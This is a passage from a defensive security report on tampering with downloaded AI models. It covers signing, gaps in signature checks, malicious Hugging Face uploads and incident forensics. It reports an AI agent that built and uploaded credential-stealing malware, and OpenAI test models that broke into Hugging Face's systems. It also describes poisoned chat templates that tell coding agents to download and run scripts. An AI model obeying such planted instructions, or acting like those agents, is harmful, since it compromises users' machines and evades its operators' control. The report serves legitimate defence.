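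Sentry also hashes only the model's numerical arrays, so its digest doesn't cover Python files, the configuration or the tokenizer. Pickle weights raise a similar timing problem, because they can run code while the program reads them.

A loader could check code before running it without bringing back the delay that Gan and Ghodsi set out to remove. GPT2-XL takes up about 8.6 gigabytes, so hashing it in 26 seconds means processing roughly 330 megabytes a second. At that speed, an ordinary processor would hash a 20-kilobyte `modeling_heron.py` in less than a tenth of a millisecond. The loader could check the signature and all the small files first, import the code, and then check the weights on the GPU.

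For this arrangement, a lab would have to sign both kinds of digest, because Sentry computes its model digest from arrays in memory and the standard tool computes its digests from files.

### Who signs and who checks in 2026

NVIDIA has gone furthest in signing models. Its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* says that since March 2025 it has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue, using the OpenSSF format. Users have to download the signature and run the check themselves.

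NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* explains that NIM, the company's own software for running models, also doesn't check these signatures automatically. NIM compares downloaded files with checksums, and users must verify the signature in a separate manual step. The instructions have them download the certificate from an NVIDIA server, so an attacker who had compromised the bank's decrypting proxy could replace the model, signature and certificate together. The engineer should get the certificate once by another route and keep it.

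IBM signs its Granite language models through Sigstore, under the account `Granite.Preview@ibm.com`. IBM's *Signature verification* calls the feature experimental and has users run the check manually.

Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and datasets, has tried signing models for their publishers. In the prototype in OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025), Kaggle signs each model with the uploader's identity during upload, then checks the signature and shows a "signed" status on the model's page. The article lists Kaggle among the hubs that have integrated the signing format but also calls the work an experiment, so it is weak evidence that every Kaggle model is signed.

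Hugging Face doesn't sign uploads in this way. Publishers can put their own signature files in a repository, but neither Transformers nor the Hugging Face client checks them during an ordinary load.

Companies can add signature checks themselves. Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* describes an optional add-on that validates signed models in Kubernetes, a system for running containers on many machines. SLSA's *Dependency provenance*, a draft format for security records, would let a company's platform record whether it checked the publisher's signature when it admitted a model. The company could then find out which models it had admitted without checking the signature.

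### What a valid signature leaves unsettled

Someone who steals the lab's signing account can sign a harmful version of Heron, and the bank's check will pass. Signing at upload makes this worse in one respect, because the hub adds the signature itself and a thief needs only the lab's hub account. A compromised hub could probably also sign as any of its publishers, since the prototype relies on the hub to vouch for who they are.

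Upload signing would still let users detect changes made by the bank's proxy or a mirror. A lab that also wants protection from a stolen hub account can sign the files before uploading them, using a separate account or a key on a hardware device. It can also have an automated build system sign them, so that users check that the signature came from a specific build process instead of a person's login.

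*Signing ML Artifacts* (2026), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), has users decide whether they trust an identity before they check its signature. This is the right order, but the engineer still has to find out which account belongs to the lab. If the account is named in Heron's README and the engineer reads the README through a malicious mirror, the attacker can replace the account name with their own and sign the model themselves. IBM avoids this problem by naming its signing account on its own website.

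The problem is smaller than finding new digests for every release, because the engineer has to solve it only once per publisher. The bank can keep a list of approved signers and investigate any change. The list would also have prevented confusion over similar names, since a computer can distinguish `release@lab.example` from `release@1ab.example` even though a person could easily mix them up.

**Conversions.** People often convert models to smaller or more convenient formats, or train them further. This changes the weights, so the original signature no longer matches. In a draft submitted to the IETF, an internet standards body, Sharif lists fine-tuning and quantization (storing weights with less precision) among the stages at which someone could tamper with a model. The person who converts Heron can sign the result, but that signature only shows who made the conversion, not that they started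 from the lab's files or changed nothing else.

Something similar happens when a hub signs another company's model. NVIDIA's example of a signed model page is for Meta's Llama 3.1. The signature lets users check that NVIDIA published those files, but they have to trust that NVIDIA obtained them correctly from Meta. The bank can avoid relying on a stranger's conversion by checking the lab's original files and converting them itself.

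An attacker who can't forge a signature may be able to delete it. A check script in one Hugging Face repository compares the weights with a digest stored beside them, then looks for a signature file. If the file is missing, the script prints a line about it, skips the signature check and finishes with "Verification complete." A mirror could therefore serve altered weights with a matching digest and no signature, and an automated job would probably continue.

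A signature check protects the bank only if it stops unsigned models from loading. That rule is hard to apply to every model today because so many publishers don't sign theirs. It would block most of the models the bank's staff want to use, and they would soon ask for exceptions.

The bank can avoid this problem by signing models itself. After the engineer has checked Heron's files against the hub over a separate connection and read the code, the bank signs the whole folder with its own key. Its loading jobs then refuse any model without that signature. This works for unsigned models and for the bank's own conversions, and the expected signer is always the same. The private key has to stay off the proxy and the model servers, or an attacker who broke into one of them could sign changed files. The engineer can also put a file with the review date in the folder before signing. The jobs can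 then reject any model that nobody has reviewed for six months, a simple version of TUF's expiry dates.

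## Known cases and what detection can show

A search on 6 December 2026 found no confirmed case of anyone changing an AI model on its way from its publisher to its users. The search was small, consisting of one web search in English, one in Chinese and two on arXiv, a site for research papers. It didn't cover news archives, so it could easily have missed a case that only the press had reported.

The closest match was a fictional story that the security company Trend Micro wrote to introduce its research on exposed container registries. *Silent Sabotage* opens with an attacker who breaks into such a registry and alters a city's traffic model, which then classifies green lights as red and issues tickets to innocent drivers.

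Attackers have tampered with AI traffic other than model downloads. Many programs reach commercial AI models through a router, a server that passes requests to several providers. According to *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026), Liu and colleagues found malicious routers in real use that can alter a model's commands to its tools or steal secrets. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) explains that such a router handles the traffic unencrypted, so its operator can leave most of it alone and interfere only when a trigger appears.

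These routers change a model's answers, not its files. Like the hijacked updates of ordinary software and the poisoned build cache at Ultralytics, these cases show that attackers use intermediaries, but not how often anyone tampers with a model during download.

### Malicious uploads in November 2026

The evidence is much better for harmful models that attackers upload to a hub themselves. On 26 November the security project Malspark scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports that five were malicious, or about one in 655,000. The five had 2,428 downloads by the next day.

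All five used GGUF, a format that can hold a model's weights and chat template in one file. An account called Mir2k uploaded two of them with a Windows trojan stored after the weights, in a part of the file that loading programs don't read. Their chat templates were clean until 26 November, when the account replaced them with templates that made the model show users a command that would start the trojan if run. The other three came from an account called timdedid, and their templates contained instructions for coding agents to download and run a script.

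The "2400+ Victims" in the headline is an overstatement. Hugging Face counts downloads, not people, as Düzgün acknowledges, and loading one of the Mir2k files didn't infect anyone by itself. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* that nobody knows how many computers the trojan reached.

The count of five also covers only the two techniques the scan looked for, harmful chat templates and bytes hidden in GGUF files. The scan read 572,184 templates without running them, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026). Neither technique needs custom code, so the result is weak evidence about repositories with harmful Python files.

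A campaign that had ended two days earlier did use custom code. JFrog's researchers found it on 24 November, and ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarizes their report. JFrog concluded with high confidence that an AI agent had built, uploaded and tested the malware. The agent published a fake Llama model whose configuration pointed to Python files that stole credentials. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the code ran on the agent's own machine and published the operator's keys.

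Five hours later the same account published a second model, which had no weights and drew no warning from the hub. Hugging Face disabled the account's 13 repositories the same day. Two were bait, nine were malformed test repositories, and the names of the last two suggest they were for stolen data.

The malware sent the data it stole to a repository on Hugging Face, so JFrog could look there for data from real victims, and found none. This check is better evidence of whether the malware did harm than a download count, but it is possible only when researchers can see where the attacker collects the data.

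The Next Web (2026) reported in May that Protect AI, a security company that scans models for Hugging Face, had examined more than four million models and found about 352,000 "unsafe or suspicious issues" in 51,700 of them, or about 1.3%. That is some ten thousand times as many models as Malspark's five, but Protect AI's figure includes any model that its automated scanner flagged, while Malspark counted only models that it judged to be attacks.

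Another approach is to run a model and watch what it does. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (2026) describes a detector that does this and reports four real malware samples on Hugging Face, which removed one of them within two days of being notified. A company could in principle test the copy it downloaded in the same way. This might catch a file that was changed on the way, but only if the harmful behaviour appeared during the test.

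#### A copy that outlived the takedown

By 29 November, Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories that Malspark found. Cornelißen discovered that one of the timdedid models was still available from Ollama's registry, where it had 173 downloads. He could identify the model without downloading it because the digest in the registry's manifest matched the one Malspark had published.

The bank can search its own proxy and caches for known bad files in the same way, even if someone has renamed them. The search wouldn't find a version of `modeling_heron.py` that an attacker had altered only for the bank, because nobody would have published its digest.

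### What hub scanners examine

Hugging Face scans every file in a repository for malware at each commit, according to its *Malware Scanning* documentation. Cornelißen, also citing the hub's documentation, gives a limit of 2 GB per file. If that is right, the scanner skips many weights files, though a Python file would be well under the limit. Antivirus and pickle scanners raised no alert on the five GGUF models while they were online, according to ThreatRoundup.

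Other hubs may do less. When Digregorio and colleagues tested scanners in 2025, Hugging Face was the only major hub with built-in scanning.

Better scanners on the hub wouldn't help with interception, because they scan only when there is a new commit, and a change on the bank's proxy doesn't create one.

### Whether few reports mean low risk

It is tempting to conclude from the lack of cases that the risk is low. Written out, the argument has four steps:

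1. If attackers often changed models on the way to users, some of the victims would notice.
2. Some of those victims would work out that the change happened after the file left the hub.
3. Some of them would publish what they found.
4. There are no such reports, so these attacks are rare and the risk to any one user is low.

Victims could easily miss the tampering. The hub never scans the changed copy, and if a mirror sent it only to the bank, colleagues elsewhere who checked their own copies of Heron would find nothing wrong.

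A victim who noticed something, such as a stolen password, might not trace it to the model. If the bank's logs record the repository and commit but no digest of the file that ran, an investigator who checks the clean copy on the hub will probably rule out Heron.

Detected tampering may also go unreported. Security companies can see malicious uploads to public sites and gain attention by reporting them. Outside researchers can't see a changed file on a bank's internal proxy, however, and the bank may keep it private to avoid embarrassment.

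How much the silence is worth depends on how likely any one attack is to become public. If that chance is p, and there have been n independent attacks, then:

Chance of no public reports = (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose there had been 100 attacks. If each had a 10% chance of becoming public, the chance of hearing about none would be about 1 in 38,000, so silence would be strong evidence against that many attacks. With only a 1% chance each, the figure would be 37%, and silence would be very weak evidence. Nobody knows the real value of p, but for the reasons above it is probably low. A small search lowers it further, because it can miss public reports.

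#### Uploading is cheaper

Interception is harder than uploading a fake model and reaches fewer people, which is a better reason to think it is rare than the lack of reported cases. An attacker can upload a fake model for almost nothing, and anyone can download it. To change Heron on its way to the bank, the attacker must first gain control of a proxy, mirror or network, and can then reach only the people who use it.

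Attackers seem to find uploading easy. *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes pages on both sites that steered users toward password-stealing malware. In May, HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reported a fake copy of an OpenAI model that became the top trending repository on Hugging Face, with about 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours.

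HiddenLayer thought the download figure was almost certainly inflated, and 657 of the 667 accounts that had liked the repository had names in two patterns that looked automatically generated. Even a genuine download did not necessarily produce a victim, because people had to run a script from the repository themselves. But if only one download in a hundred was genuine, the fake would still have reached about 2,400 people in less than a day, which is more than most company proxies serve.

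This argument is convincing when applied to criminals who will take anyone's passwords or cryptocurrency. It is much weaker for an attacker who wants to get into one particular bank. The bank's staff may never download a strange model from an unknown account, especially if they can use only approved models, but a changed copy of Heron would reach them under a name the bank had already approved. The attackers who redirected Notepad++ updates targeted particular victims, although they could presumably have sent malware to far more people.

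An ordinary user is far more likely to download a fake upload than an intercepted model. A bank can't safely assume the same odds for its own proxy, because an attacker who is already inside it for another reason needs little extra effort to change one text file.

### The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

An intruder at the hub could be worse than one at any mirror, because mirrors and proxies get their files from the hub. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that AI models OpenAI was testing broke into part of Hugging Face's systems in July 2026.

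Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, said that the company had found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces (applications it hosts for users), and that it had verified its container images and published packages as clean.

Hugging Face's claim about images and packages is stronger than its claim about models because the company could compare the images and packages with their expected digests. They matched, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a summary of the longer report that followed on 27 July. The July disclosure doesn't explain how the company checked the models, so it's unclear how much weight to give its statement that it found "no evidence of tampering".

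Each model's Git history on Hugging Face would be useful for such a check. Staff could list the commits made during the intrusion and ask the publishers about any that looked odd. If an intruder had replaced a stored file without making a commit, the file's digest would no longer match the one in the history. For weights, staff could hash the stored files again and compare them with the pointers. An intruder might rewrite the history as well, but the lab's own clone of Heron would still have the original hashes. According to Hugging Face, Storage Buckets, the hub's other kind of storage, keep no earlier versions, so this method wouldn't work there.

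None of these checks would reveal a server that stored the genuine file but sent a changed one to a few users. Detecting that would require delivery logs or copies from the users' machines. The intruder was active inside Hugging Face for about two and a half days, ending on 13 July, according to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. A bank that downloaded Heron in that period could determine whether its own copy was changed by comparing the copy's digest with the lab's.

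The intruder gained permission to change some of Hugging Face's source code, but the company found no unauthorized commits, branches or changes to its automated jobs. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* describes the company's conclusions as "bounded findings", because the absence of a harmful package doesn't mean the intruder couldn't have made one. noze also notes that no independent forensic investigation had confirmed the report, although outside specialists worked with the company.

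The findings still deserve considerable weight because Hugging Face published a detailed timeline and disclosed the write access, which it had an incentive to play down. But it could examine only its own systems, so its findings don't cover mirrors or corporate proxies.

### Telling the causes apart

If the bank's security team suspects that Heron's code stole a password, the team should save copies of `modeling_heron.py` from the hub cache, the module cache and the proxy before anyone clears a cache or restarts a container. It should also record the files' digests and dates. Deleting the module cache after every job is good protection, but it destroys the best evidence, so each job should log the digests of its Python files before it imports them.

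The team then needs to get the genuine digest for the same commit by a route that avoids the proxy. It also needs the proxy's logs, the client's `HF_ENDPOINT` setting, the issuer of the certificate the client received, and someone at the lab who can confirm which commits are the lab's. The Eclipse Foundation's *Don't become the next Trivy* similarly distinguishes, for ordinary software, between downloading a file with a certain name and running a file that matches its expected origin.

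A clean second download doesn't rule out tampering at the proxy, because the attacker may have stopped or may be sending the investigators the genuine file.

Someone can also take over a publisher's account name without breaking into the account. Unit 42, a security research group, found that when a publisher deletes its Hugging Face account, anyone can register the old name. The team should rule this out before blaming the network.

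| What the team finds | Most likely cause | What else to check |
|---|---|---|
| The file that ran matches the hub's copy, but the lab didn't write it | Upstream compromise | Whether someone else has registered the lab's old account name |
| The proxy's stored copy differs from the hub's at the same commit | A poisoned cache on the proxy | Whether the file was already bad when the proxy fetched it |
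| The proxy's copy is clean, but several machines received the same changed file | Interception between the proxy and the machines, or a proxy that alters its replies | Certificate issuers, plain HTTP, and whether the proxy's copy has since been replaced |
| Only one machine's hub cache has the changed file, and its date is later than the download | Local cache poisoning | Who could write to the folder, and whether the date is reliable |
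| The hub cache is clean, but the module cache has a changed file | Local cache poisoning, or a leftover from an earlier bad download | Older logs and backups of the hub cache |
| The file is a genuine but older version | A stale mirror or a rollback attack | Whether other users of the mirror received the newer version |
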